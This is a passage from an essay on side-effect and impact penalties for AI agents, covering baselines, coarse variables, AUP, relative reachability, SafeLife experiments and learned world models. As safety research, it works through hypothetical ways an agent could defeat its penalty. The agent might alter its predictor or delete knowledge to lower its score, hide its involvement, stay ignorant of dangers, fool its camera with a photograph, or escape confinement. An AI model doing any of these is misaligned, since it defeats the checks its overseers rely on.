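They also consider making the agent occasionally take each action at random, at times it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what each action does. This is roughly how the learned agents in the 2020 gridworlds found out about no-ops. But an unpredictable exception can have different consequences from a regular habit. In their example, an agent applies for a security job, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a small chance of a random theft but would not hire an agent that steals routinely. Random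 pauses are therefore better evidence for a baseline of a single no-op than for one of lasting inaction. If a robot skips one watering and the plants survive, that gives little evidence about what would happen if it never watered them.

### Two AIs that aim a laser

Armstrong and Levinstein describe another agent with a false supposition, this time given to it deliberately by its designers. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice computes one coordinate for the laser and considers only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so Alice's answer has almost no impact. Bob computes the other coordinate, supposing that Alice is off. Both are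 in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

This works only if neither AI can observe the other. If they are mobile robots, Alice may see Bob at work and still have to plan for worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds, what she saw must have a strange explanation, such as a faulty camera or an elaborate hoax. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined, and they doubt that the robots would keep aiming the laser with low impact.

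They considered having each AI form general concepts of low impact while supposing that the other AI is off, then apply those concepts when the other is on. But a plan in which nothing happens if Bob is off and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on also has a low impact under the supposition that Bob is off. They knew of no easy way to rule out concepts that would allow such a plan.

An AI with a switched-off baseline also has constant evidence against its supposition, since it is running. It can avoid the contradiction by computing the baseline only from information available before the wire carried the signal. But then it can't use anything it has learned since, such as whether a gust came last night. A unit-level counterfactual would let it keep what it learned about the gust and drop only what followed from its being on, if its causal model separates the two.

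### A separate variable for the action

In practice, engineers avoid most of this by making the action a separate input. A program can compute AUP's $Q(s, \varnothing)$ whether or not the agent is about to do nothing, without using the agent's predictions of its own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant agree that the five-and-ten problem looks easy from outside, because whoever describes it has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. Although they don't expect intelligent machines to get stuck on the problem, they use it to show that nobody has a full account of what it means to consider an action one won't take.

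Giving up the separate input can also make learning less reliable. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined a variant that predicts its actions and observations with the same model. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this model never reliably learns even a world in which each observation copies the last action. After a technical correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1, the model learns any deterministic world. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose the sequences that cause the failure, so the failure may not affect its behaviour, but keeping the separate input avoids the question.

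The separate variable is not enough when other agents decide in the same way, for instance because they run on the same base model. Suppose ten copies of one AI each control a pump on the same pond, and the fish die if five or more pumps run. Each copy measures its impact by comparing running its pump with leaving it off. If its model changes only its own action, the other nine pumps keep running and the fish die either way. Each copy therefore calculates zero impact, incurs no penalty, and runs its pump. If a copy instead treats its own choice as evidence about the others, then leaving its pump off means that theirs are off too and the fish live. Running the pump now has a large impact, and a sufficiently heavy penalty keeps all ten off.

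Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason in the second way. The researchers chose conditioning partly because it lets similar agents cooperate, and partly because today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. They also point out that an agent with a separate action variable can always behave the same way if it models the environment only through those conditional predictions. So a designer who adds a separate variable still has to choose between the two answers about the pond.

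Armstrong and Levinstein saw that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact together, and suggested making each one indifferent to the others. If this means that each AI plans as though the others were off, as in the laser example, the proposal fails in the pond example. Each of the ten copies would predict that only one pump would run and the fish would live, so all ten would pump.

A designer could instead connect all ten copies to a single noisy wire, so that in the baseline no pumps run and the fish live. But if a copy assumes that the other nine will pump no matter what it does, it expects the penalty for dead fish even with its own pump off, so it may as well pump. The shared wire provides a suitable baseline, but each copy still has to predict what its own choice implies about the other nine.

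## The breakfast that decides an election: how much detail the AI can predict

Even after a designer chooses a baseline, the size of an impact penalty depends on how much of the future the AI can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this with an AI that makes breakfast on the morning of a very close election. It serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits. Partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because all sorts of minor effects could swing an election that close. In their view, a change should count if one could have predicted it beforehand from knowing that the AI would be on.

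### Why a literal comparison fails

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI is never turned on. A complete physical description of a world either includes a running AI or doesn't, so every such description has probability zero in one of the two cases, AI on or AI off. The absolute differences in probability over all possible worlds therefore add up to 2, the maximum, whether the AI makes toast or takes over the planet.

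Comparing two actions of a running AI doesn't help much, because many physical systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in them grow exponentially. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) discusses how long a forecast of such a system stays useful. In the standard formula, the time is roughly

$$T_p \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

where δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error we can tolerate and λ is the rate of growth. If errors double every day, a difference of a millimetre grows to a kilometre in 20 days, and measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely gains only ten more days. Turbulent flows may have a worse form of unpredictability, in which better measurements eventually stop helping at all.

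A penalty that every action maxes out has no effect on which action the AI chooses. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in his article *Low impact* that this could even allow deliberate harm. If any movement will rearrange the whole atmosphere, the AI incurs no extra penalty for causing a hurricane where one is useful to it. He also warns that the fault could appear late. An AI with a crude model, in which each action affects only a few things, may behave carefully throughout its training. Once it learns that every action affects everything, the penalty no longer distinguishes between actions.

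### Billions of coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to group together worlds that are alike in the respects that somebody has chosen to track. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of such variables. For each world $w$, the list of their values is $V_w$, and two worlds with the same list belong to the same group. The impact is the largest difference in the probability of any group with the AI on ($X$) and off ($\neg X$):

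$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI only estimates the probabilities of their values. The variables don't need perfect definitions either. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can simply mean the signal on a particular wire, even in a world where the stock exchange doesn't exist. But a variable mustn't directly reveal whether the AI is on. The AI's own electricity use is therefore unsuitable, but a whole country's is suitable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

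The variables are meant to make it hard for an AI to gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set them all to their expected values, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control.

When there are so many variables, each group of worlds becomes very improbable, which is a problem for the formula. Suppose the only variable is the winner of an election that is a coin toss without the AI, and the AI makes Alice's victory certain. The impact is 0.5. Now add nine unrelated variables that are also coin tosses. There are 1,024 groups, each with a baseline probability of about 0.001, and the largest change in any group's probability is also about 0.001. The AI has done the same thing, but its score has dropped by a factor of about 500.

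*The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier post by Armstrong, adds up the differences over all groups instead. Half that sum is 0.5 whether there is one variable or ten. The later paper also allows "softer" versions of the maximum, so the fault is in one formula and not in the idea of grouping worlds.

### The same breakfast with two predictors

For the breakfast, one variable is enough: who wins. If the AI is off, the voter makes their own breakfast and is equally likely to choose apricots or biscuits. Alice therefore wins with probability 0.5. If the AI is on, it serves apricots. A weak model of the world can't tell what difference this makes, while a strong model knows the voter well:

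| Predictor | Alice wins, AI off | Alice wins, AI serves apricots | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strong model | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The voter, the apricots and the election are the same in both rows. The AI with the strong model couldn't lower its impact by serving biscuits instead, because they would lower Alice's chances to 0.05, which is also a difference of 0.45. It could toss a coin to choose the breakfast, since Alice's chances are still 0.5 before the toss. But if it recalculates the penalty after the coin lands, the impact is 0.45 again.

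Armstrong and Levinstein's conclusion about the breakfast therefore holds only for the weak model. They note in a footnote that an AI's limited ability to predict helps here, because it separates small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. An AI with the weak model can't use breakfast to pick a winner, but one with the strong model can, and if it served enough wavering voters it could decide many close elections.

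The result also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the AI's weak model predicts that breakfast will sway the voter, but not in which direction. It gives equal odds to apricots raising Alice's chances to 0.95 or lowering them to 0.05. If the AI averages these before comparing, it gets 0.5 on both sides of the comparison and an impact of 0. If it estimates the size of the difference directly, it gets 0.45 whichever way the voter is swayed. Armstrong recommends averaging first, because otherwise an AI that can predict that its actions will move a hurricane, but not where, would have to count this as a large impact.

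### Does chaos keep the penalty low?

In the comments on that post, Yudkowsky predicted that coarse variables would lead an AI to use enormous power to cancel its own butterfly effects. In his example, an AI answers "yes" to a mathematical question, someone sneezes on seeing the answer, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

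Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI would have nothing to cancel. The penalty compares the AI's estimates, and a sneeze hardly changes the estimated probability of a hurricane. He suggested imagining a million possible events, with the hurricane striking if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event changes whether the hurricane strikes, but if even one of the others is a fair coin toss, the probability stays at exactly 50%.

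The AI would need to be nearly certain of almost all the other events. If it is 99% sure of each, changing one event shifts the probability by 0.98^n, where n is the number of other events. That is 0.82 with 10 other events, 0.13 with 100 and about two billionths with 1,000.

*Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophy paper on the butterfly effect, describes the same combination, in which a tornado depends on a butterfly's flap but the flap doesn't change the tornado's probability. The paper explains this by a property called mixing. In a mixing system, different sets of starting conditions eventually spread into the same distribution, just as a drop of ink spreads evenly through a glass of water wherever it falls.

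This answers the objection for hurricanes but not for effects that the AI can foresee. Another commenter imagined a mathematical answer that amounts to proving a theorem. Physicists need the theorem for a discovery, and the discovery leads to a new energy technology. An AI that foresaw those steps would expect a large impact from a one-word answer. Yudkowsky agreed that one such predictable case is enough to bring his problem back.

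Christiano's more modest proposal was to count only effects outside the AI's box during the next hour, destroy everything in the box except the answer, and read the answer after the hour ends. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure then added to the short time horizon. Christiano described the proposal as a way to formalise "stay in the box" and doubted that anyone could find a measure that would let an AI do more general tasks.

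The breakfast example is much closer to the theorem than to the hurricane. The AI has to predict one person's choice a few hours ahead, and it may know most of what that choice depends on. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes between things people can't predict because they aren't intelligent enough and things that chaos makes unpredictable for any intelligence, such as the weather more than ten days ahead. Many voters' choices are presumably of the first kind, so with a better model the AI would foresee more of the impacts of its everyday actions.

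### When better prediction makes the penalty useless

Lindner and colleagues argue that in an environment that is very sensitive to what the agent does, there may be no penalty weight that works. A high weight makes the agent do nothing, because every action has a large impact, and a weight low enough to let it act no longer prevents real damage.

We can see this by giving the breakfast AI a second option. It earns a reward of 1 for serving breakfast. Alice has promised cheap electricity for robots, so the AI could raise its total to 1.2 by serving breakfast and also stuffing the ballot box, which makes her victory certain. That has an impact of 0.5 under either model. With a penalty weight μ, the totals are:

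| Option | Weak model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Serve breakfast | 1 | 1 − 0.45μ |
| Serve breakfast and stuff the ballot box | 1.2 − 0.5μ | 1.2 − 0.5μ |

With the weak model, any weight above 0.4 makes the AI serve breakfast and leave the ballot box alone. With the strong model, no weight produces this result, because the AI stuffs the ballot box below 2.4 and does nothing above it. The strong model makes breakfast look almost as harmful as election fraud, which looks no less harmful than it did with the weak model.

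This matters most for what Lindner and colleagues call typical actions, such as moving around, which an agent needs for almost any task. If only unusual actions such as firing a weapon have unpredictable consequences, the agent loses little from a penalty that rules them out. Armstrong and Levinstein had a related worry that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI has done something, and that this might affect economic policy or the future of AI. An AI that could predict such reactions might find that every useful action has a high impact, which would leave no safe weight.

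Lindner and colleagues reject making the AI worse at prediction, even though this would restore the weak model's good behaviour, because an agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them. A cook that can't foresee how a voter will react to apricots may not foresee an allergic reaction either. They conclude that an agent with good predictions needs an equally intelligent impact measure that can distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane.

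### Coarse variables and a changing predictor

Lindner and colleagues have two doubts about whether coarse variables would solve this. One is that coarse variables don't make the world less sensitive, so small disturbances still grow until they affect large-scale features such as the weather.

That is a serious problem for a penalty that compares one actual course of events with one hypothetical course, as most implemented penalties do. It is less serious for Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, which compares probabilities. If the AI can't predict the weather with or without its action, both probabilities are the same. Lindner and colleagues also propose comparing probabilities, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent, though in 2021 they knew of no implementation. Averaging removes only what the AI can't predict, so the strong model's 0.45 would remain.

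Their other doubt is that an advanced AI might change its own features to predict better, and its designers would then no longer control how fine-grained those features are. Designers could partly prevent this by fixing the variables in the formula and letting the AI refine only the features it uses to predict them. But refining those features can still turn the weak model into the strong one. The impact of the same breakfast then rises from 0 to 0.45, although "who wins the election" is still the only variable in the formula.

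An AI could also change its predictor to lower the penalty. If the AI with the strong model deleted what it knew about the voter, its estimate would return to 0.5 and the breakfast would add no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in later versions of itself, but they did not find this fully reassuring. They warned against defining the predictor as the output of a particular piece of hardware, because the AI could modify the hardware.

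Naiff and Goel compare this to an agent that tampers with its own reward, and they think the incentive may be even stronger here. An agent that convinces itself that its plans have low impact is free to carry them out, so the false belief also helps it achieve its goals in the real world. They found little research on this problem or on the effect of honest learning on impact measures.

### Impact as the evidence an AI leaves behind

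As an alternative to predicting the future, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking back from it. If we can't tell from all the evidence available today whether a particular person lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Likewise, an AI would have a low impact if an observer 50 years later couldn't tell whether it had been on.

A perfect reasoner with access to every fact might always be able to tell. So they imagine giving this reasoner a growing random sample of the facts and ask what proportion ρ it needs before the evidence favours one answer by an expected ratio of more than 10 to 1. If an AI has reshaped the world, a tiny sample is enough, because the AI has left traces everywhere.

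Suppose there are a million records, and each trace of the AI doubles the odds that it was on. If the AI has left $n$ traces and the reasoner has a fraction $\rho$ of the records, the expected ratio is $(1+\rho)^n$. If detection requires an expected ratio of 10, the reasoner needs about 23 records when the AI has left 100,000 traces, and a third of all the records when it has left eight. With three traces, the ratio can't exceed 8 even if the reasoner has every record, so the AI goes undetected.

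As printed, the formula sets $R$ equal to the proportion needed, ρ, so $R$ is high when impact is low. Subtracting $R$ from the reward would therefore encourage the AI to be conspicuous. A designer would have to reverse the measure, for instance by using 1 − ρ.

In the breakfast example, this measure gives the result that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted, even if the AI has the strong model. Alice wins with probability 0.95 if the AI is on and 0.5 if it is off, so her victory favours "on" by a ratio of only 1.9. What she does in office adds no further evidence, because it follows from her victory whether or not the AI helped. However, if the AI stuffed the ballot box and left no other trace, the ratio would rise only to 2. An enormous effect can be poor evidence of its cause, so an AI with this penalty would have a reason to hide its involvement.

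The AI becomes easier to detect if it sways several independent elections in this way. Each election multiplies the expected ratio by 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.81, so it passes 10 after the fourth. But the reasoner has to see all four results and know which candidate the AI would have favoured in each.

The measure also depends on who is reasoning from the records, because a better reasoner needs fewer of them. Somebody also has to choose the date, the threshold and the background information. A fixed ideal reasoner's judgment wouldn't change as the AI learned more, but the AI has to estimate what that reasoner would conclude, and the estimate again depends on the AI's own predictor.

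### Foreseen and unforeseen effects

Naiff and Goel argue that only predictable effects should count. Lifting a finger can change the weather, delay a conception by seconds and cause a different person to be born, but nobody could choose actions based on such effects. When people talk about avoiding side effects, they usually mean effects that are at least partly predictable. It isn't clear that unpredictable effects are effects in the ordinary sense. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* finds that theories of causation disagree about whether the butterfly causes the tornado, and attributes this to an ambiguity in the everyday concept of a cause.

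Yudkowsky objects that a penalty on foreseeable effects confuses what the AI knows about the world with what happens in it. He asks whether it would be acceptable to release a poison as long as one didn't know whom it would hurt.

Coarse variables can handle that case if someone chooses them well. Suppose a poison in a reservoir will kill about 100 of a million people at random. If the AI tracks only whether each person survives, each person's probability of survival changes by just 0.0001. If it also tracks whether anyone dies of poisoning, the probability of at least one such death rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

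An AI that doesn't know the substance is poisonous is harder to deal with. Its estimates stay the same, so it incurs no penalty, and running a test could only increase that penalty. Penalizing foreseen effects can therefore give an AI a reason not to find out. Estimating the size of the difference directly would partly account for the danger, but it would also bring back the penalty for moving unknown hurricanes.

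Whether an AI can foresee an effect is also a poor guide to how much the effect matters. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that calculates that its work has put the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits in a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. But hardly anyone would want an AI to give up useful work to avoid the shift in orbits.

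One compromise is to count whatever a competent predictor could have foreseen, whether or not the AI did. Designers would then have to calculate the penalty with a separate model that the AI can't alter. The penalty would cover the poison but not the hurricanes, and the AI couldn't reduce it by staying ignorant. But if the model also included the voter's tastes, it would still give the apricots an impact of 0.45.

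## The vase and the carpet: how the description of states sets the penalty

Two engineers who agree on everything that will happen in a room can still compute different penalties for the same accident if they represent its states differently. Relative reachability averages over states, and the original form of AUP draws auxiliary rewards defined over states. Both therefore depend on the *state representation*, the variables a world model uses to distinguish states.

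### Four states or twenty

Suppose a robot works in a room with a vase, which is whole or broken, and a carpet, which is clean or stained. Ignoring the robot's position, the room has four states. Both kinds of damage are permanent. At the start the robot can reach all four states. Once it breaks the vase it can reach only two, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a deviation of 2/4 = 0.5. Staining the carpet instead also cuts off two states, so it scores 0.5.

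The room stays the same, but an engineer now improves the model by recording which of nine places the whole vase is in. The robot can carry the vase from any of these places to any other. With nine ways for the vase to be whole, one way for it to be broken and two conditions of the carpet, there are 20 states. Breaking the vase cuts off 18 of them and scores 0.9. Staining the carpet cuts off 10 and still scores 0.5.

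More detail about the broken vase has the opposite effect. Suppose the vase breaks into two pieces, and the robot can put each piece in any of the nine places:

| What the model records about the vase | States | Break the vase | Stain the carpet | Stain the carpet once the vase is broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole or broken | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Position if whole | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
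| Position if whole, position of each piece if broken | 180 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

With a penalty weight of 0.5, a robot that can gain 0.3 by taking a shortcut through the vase would take it under the first and third descriptions but not under the second. The last column is also worrying because, in the model with 20 states, a robot that has already broken the vase can ruin the carpet with almost no penalty. At that point, it has only two reachable states left to lose.

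Adding detail to the description of states changes the scores here only if the damage removes or creates that detail. Adding a dial with 100 positions, which works whether or not the vase is whole, multiplies the number of states by 100 but leaves every score in the table unchanged.

Relative reachability was designed to make the penalty grow with the amount of damage, and the description of states also affects how it grows. Suppose a room has 100 vases. If the model records the condition of each one, breaking $k$ of them gives a deviation of $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first vase adds 0.5, the first ten together add about 0.999, and the other ninety add less than 0.001 in total. If the model records only how many vases are whole, there are 101 states and breaking $k$ vases gives a deviation of $k/101$, so each vase adds the same amount.

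### Weights on states

People value access to some states more than to others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2019 that each state could have its own weight in the sum. In the model with 20 states, each of the 18 states with a whole vase could have a weight of 1/36, and each of the two states with a broken vase a weight of 1/4. The penalty for breaking the vase would then return to its original value, 18/36 = 0.5.

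Whoever chooses these weights has to know that the nine positions are versions of one valuable thing, which might not be true. If the owner is a photographer who needs the vase in all nine places, a higher penalty for breaking it could be right.

More generally, let the weights of all the states with a whole vase add up to $p$, and those of all the states with a clean carpet add up to $q$. Then the penalty is exactly $p$ for breaking the vase and $q$ for staining the carpet. A designer who wants to protect an expensive carpet more than a cheap vase can choose $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.05$, but nothing about how the room works gives a reason to prefer those numbers to any others. In this room, choosing the weights amounts to choosing the penalty for each kind of damage. Krakovna and colleagues thought that the weights could come from human feedback, which would be a way of learning those penalties.

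A penalty can't include every state in a large world, because exact relative reachability needs a number for each pair of states. Twenty states take 400 numbers, and a million states take a trillion. When Krakovna and colleagues ran experiments in 2020, the exact calculation ran out of memory on a small puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Their learned approximation was able to run because it drew its goals from a store of only 100 states the agent had visited. It reduced the number of boxes stuck in irreversible positions from 3 per episode to about 1.

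Sampling doesn't remove the dependence on the description. A state sampled uniformly from the 20 has a whole vase nine times out of ten, so the average penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.9. If the states are sampled from experience, the penalty also depends on what the agent has done. If it broke the vase early in most of its practice episodes, most of its stored states have a broken vase, and the penalty for breaking the vase again will be small.

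### Random auxiliary rewards

AUP replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary rewards. In the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues created each reward by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. These numbers were chosen without regard to vases, but they still depend on what counts as a separate state.

To see how much, consider a very patient robot that can go to the best state within reach and stay there. What it collects per step is then the highest number among the states it can reach. The highest of $n$ random numbers is $n/(n+1)$ on average, which gives these values:

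| | 4 states | 20 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any damage | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| After breaking the vase | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After staining the carpet | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Average loss from breaking the vase | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Average loss from staining the carpet | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Recording the vase's position makes the penalty for the vase nearly seven times the penalty for the carpet. Under relative reachability the ratio was 1.8. The carpet's penalty also falls, although the new detail has nothing to do with the carpet.

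A designer could avoid this by using one reward for an unbroken vase and another for a clean carpet, since the vase's position affects neither reward, but the designer would have to think of both. Turner and colleagues suggested getting such rewards from the agent's earlier tasks. An agent might first learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep what it learned about each task as an auxiliary reward for a more ambitious job. The designer would not have to list every possible accident, but the agent would protect the carpet only if one of its earlier tasks had involved carpets.

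The choice may matter less than this suggests, since five random rewards were enough in the 2019 gridworlds. Turner and colleagues argued that if the values of different goals were unrelated, finding a random reward that resembled "don't have side effects" would probably take an enormous number of draws.

But five rewards may have been enough because those gridworlds were small, as the vase room shows. For the patient robot, a random reward registers an accident only if the accident cuts off the highest-reward state the robot could have reached. If the accident cuts off half the states, all five rewards miss it only 3% of the time. In a larger world, an accident might cut off only 1% of the states, and all five would then miss it 95% of the time.

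The loss also shrinks as the number of states grows. In a world with a billion reachable states, staining a carpet still cuts off half of them, but the best remaining state is almost as good as the best one before, so the average loss is about a billionth. An agent that discounts the future would lose more, because an almost equally good state is worth less to it if it takes longer to reach. Still, drawing a separate number for every state seems like a poor choice for a large world.

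### A learned encoding in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tried AUP in SafeLife, whose worlds have billions of states, using a reward computed from an image. *SafeLife 1.0*, the paper that introduced SafeLife, had said that both AUP and relative reachability needed further research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell comes to life, dies or stays as it is depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It can also damage a pattern by walking past, because cells in the eight squares around it stop changing. Its task is to create grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones, and it earns nothing for leaving green patterns alone. A score hidden from the agent compares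 the green cells at the end with where they would have been if the world had run on without the agent.

The auxiliary reward took three stages to build and use:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the images from this stage to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. They let it keep only one number per image, and this number became the auxiliary reward.
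2. A second network trained for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
3. The agent learned its task over another 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for actions that changed this estimate compared with a no-op.

As an alternative encoding, the researchers shrank the image and added up its pixels with random weights, a *random projection*. Neither encoding used any information about which cells people wanted to keep. There were four tasks, with 18 runs for most methods, spread over four sets of eight random worlds. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

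| Task | Side effects, learned encoding | Reward, learned encoding | Random projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher | little benefit, and less reward than the learned encoding |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower | slightly worse than the learned encoding on both |
| Create grey cells, with random sources of new cells | 39% | 111% | 52%, but see below |
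| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | no benefit |

The encoding clearly mattered on the first task, where both versions of AUP had access to the same kind of image and only the learned encoding prevented most of the damage. The third task is harder to interpret because Turner and colleagues give incompatible accounts of how the random projection performed. They first write that it did extremely poorly, then that it matched the learned encoding on reward and cut side effects by 48%. Their later discussion agrees with the second account.

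AUP did worst on the task of removing red cells, where it prevented only a quarter of the side effects. A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, prevented far more, though the agent earned less reward. Its success was partly due to a lucky choice of description, because a count of changed cells is close to the hidden score when nothing else in the world moves. When the world had random sources of new cells, the agent with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward.

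Turner and colleagues also varied the encoding on the first task. Keeping 4, 16 or 64 numbers per image generally caused more side effects than keeping one, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder to learn. But one number may be too few to describe many different worlds, and an encoding with 16 numbers looked promising when every episode took place in a new world. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one made things worse, unlike in the gridworlds, where it had helped, and the researchers couldn't explain why. At the default settings, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised learner in these runs, compared with 28% in the main experiment, so the result depends a good deal on which worlds are drawn.

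They attributed the success of a single reward to the number of goals that the same damage affects, much as they had for the gridworld results. That may be right, but they didn't establish what the one number measured. They also suspected that the penalty might be helping the agent learn its task, since it sometimes learned faster with the penalty. On the third task, episodes were a third shorter with the penalty, which would leave the agent less time to disturb anything. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the second task episodes were much longer with the penalty and side effects still fell.

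I think the experiment is good evidence that designers can prevent some damage without listing what to protect. It is weaker evidence that they can ignore how states are described, because the two encodings gave such different results.

One result in the paper does hold for every auxiliary reward. If an agent can certainly get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$, then for any reward between 0 and 1 the values of the two states differ by at most

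$$\frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.97, as in SafeLife, and two steps each way, the difference is at most about 2 out of a possible 33. Moving a vase that the agent can easily move back therefore carries only a small penalty, whichever rewards the designer picks. This guarantee requires that the agent can return to the same state. It no longer applies if a new model also records the faint scratches a vase leaves on the floor, because the agent can then never return to that state.

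### When the agent replaces its model

A learning agent will sometimes replace its whole model, and the old states may have no exact counterparts in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addresses this problem. An *ontology* is the set of states or things in an agent's model, and an *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms as such, it can't tell which states satisfy its goal.

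De Blanc proposes translating the new states into old ones. The translation φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the value of the new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. A second translation maps old states to new ones. A program searches for a pair of translations that makes the two models' predictions roughly agree. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations.

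He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, and the places next to them with the two old inner places. It split the new middle place almost equally between those two inner places. The agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end.

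In the vase room, a translation could keep the penalty stable. If all nine positions translate to "whole", a random reward drawn over the original four states gives the same number to every position. The AUP penalty is then 0.13 for both breaking the vase and staining the carpet, as before. If the designers discard the old rewards and draw new ones over the 20 states, the penalty is 0.29 for breaking the vase and 0.04 for staining the carpet. So the penalty can depend on whether they drew the rewards before or after the model improved.

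But the translation has to be correct. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. In the four-state room, the vase and the carpet have the same structure because each has a good condition that the robot can permanently destroy, so a program can avoid matching the vase with the carpet only by using the observations.

A translation also can't assign a value to a difference that the old model didn't represent. Suppose the new model separates sound vases from vases with hidden cracks that will leak when filled. Both translate to "whole", so the agent can give a vase a hidden crack without penalty. De Blanc acknowledged that his method was ad hoc, worked only for a limited class of models and would take too much computation for large ones.

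Another option is to define goals by what the agent observes, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the agent may be able to manipulate its observations. The SafeLife reward takes this approach, since it is computed from an image. Such a reward would still be defined if the model changed, but a robot that could hold a photograph of the vase in front of its camera might break the vase and lose little reward.

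### Reachability in learned models

In recent robotics, the states themselves are often learned. A neural network compresses each camera image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers with no agreed meaning, and the world model predicts how these numbers will change. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) computes reachability inside such a model, and in one of its tests a latent state consists of 544 numbers.

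Their aim is to prevent particular failures, such as a robot arm spilling sweets from an open bag. They train a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe. It gives each latent state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure. The safety value of a state is then

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that follows action $a$. A negative value means that the robot has already failed or, as far as the model can predict, will fail whatever it does. When the value is about to become negative, a safety policy takes over. This reduced failures by 63.6% compared with a robot that had only learned to imitate demonstrations.

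This method doesn't have the problem of the nine positions, because it checks whether the robot can still avoid a failure, not what share of all states it can still reach. Dividing one kind of spill into a hundred kinds therefore makes no difference. But people have to say what counts as a failure, and the guarantee covers only what the model represents. Nakamura and colleagues write that the robot can guarantee only that it will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

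*AnySafe* (2025) instead specifies failures by similarity. A threshold sets how close a latent state may come to an example of what the robot should avoid. The encoding determines which situations count as similar. If it places a cracked vase close to an intact one, any threshold that separates them will also rule out many harmless states.

Computing relative reachability in a latent space would require knowing which states the agent can reach, and distance is a poor guide to that. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) identifies straight-line distance as the main cause of the planning failures it examines. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes how a state can look close to the goal in latent space although the agent has no way of reaching it. It adds a training signal for whether the agent can reach a state within a given number of actions, but the labels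 come from recorded behaviour, so they only approximate what is possible. A plan that reaches the goal in the model may still fail in the true environment, so *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) judges success there.

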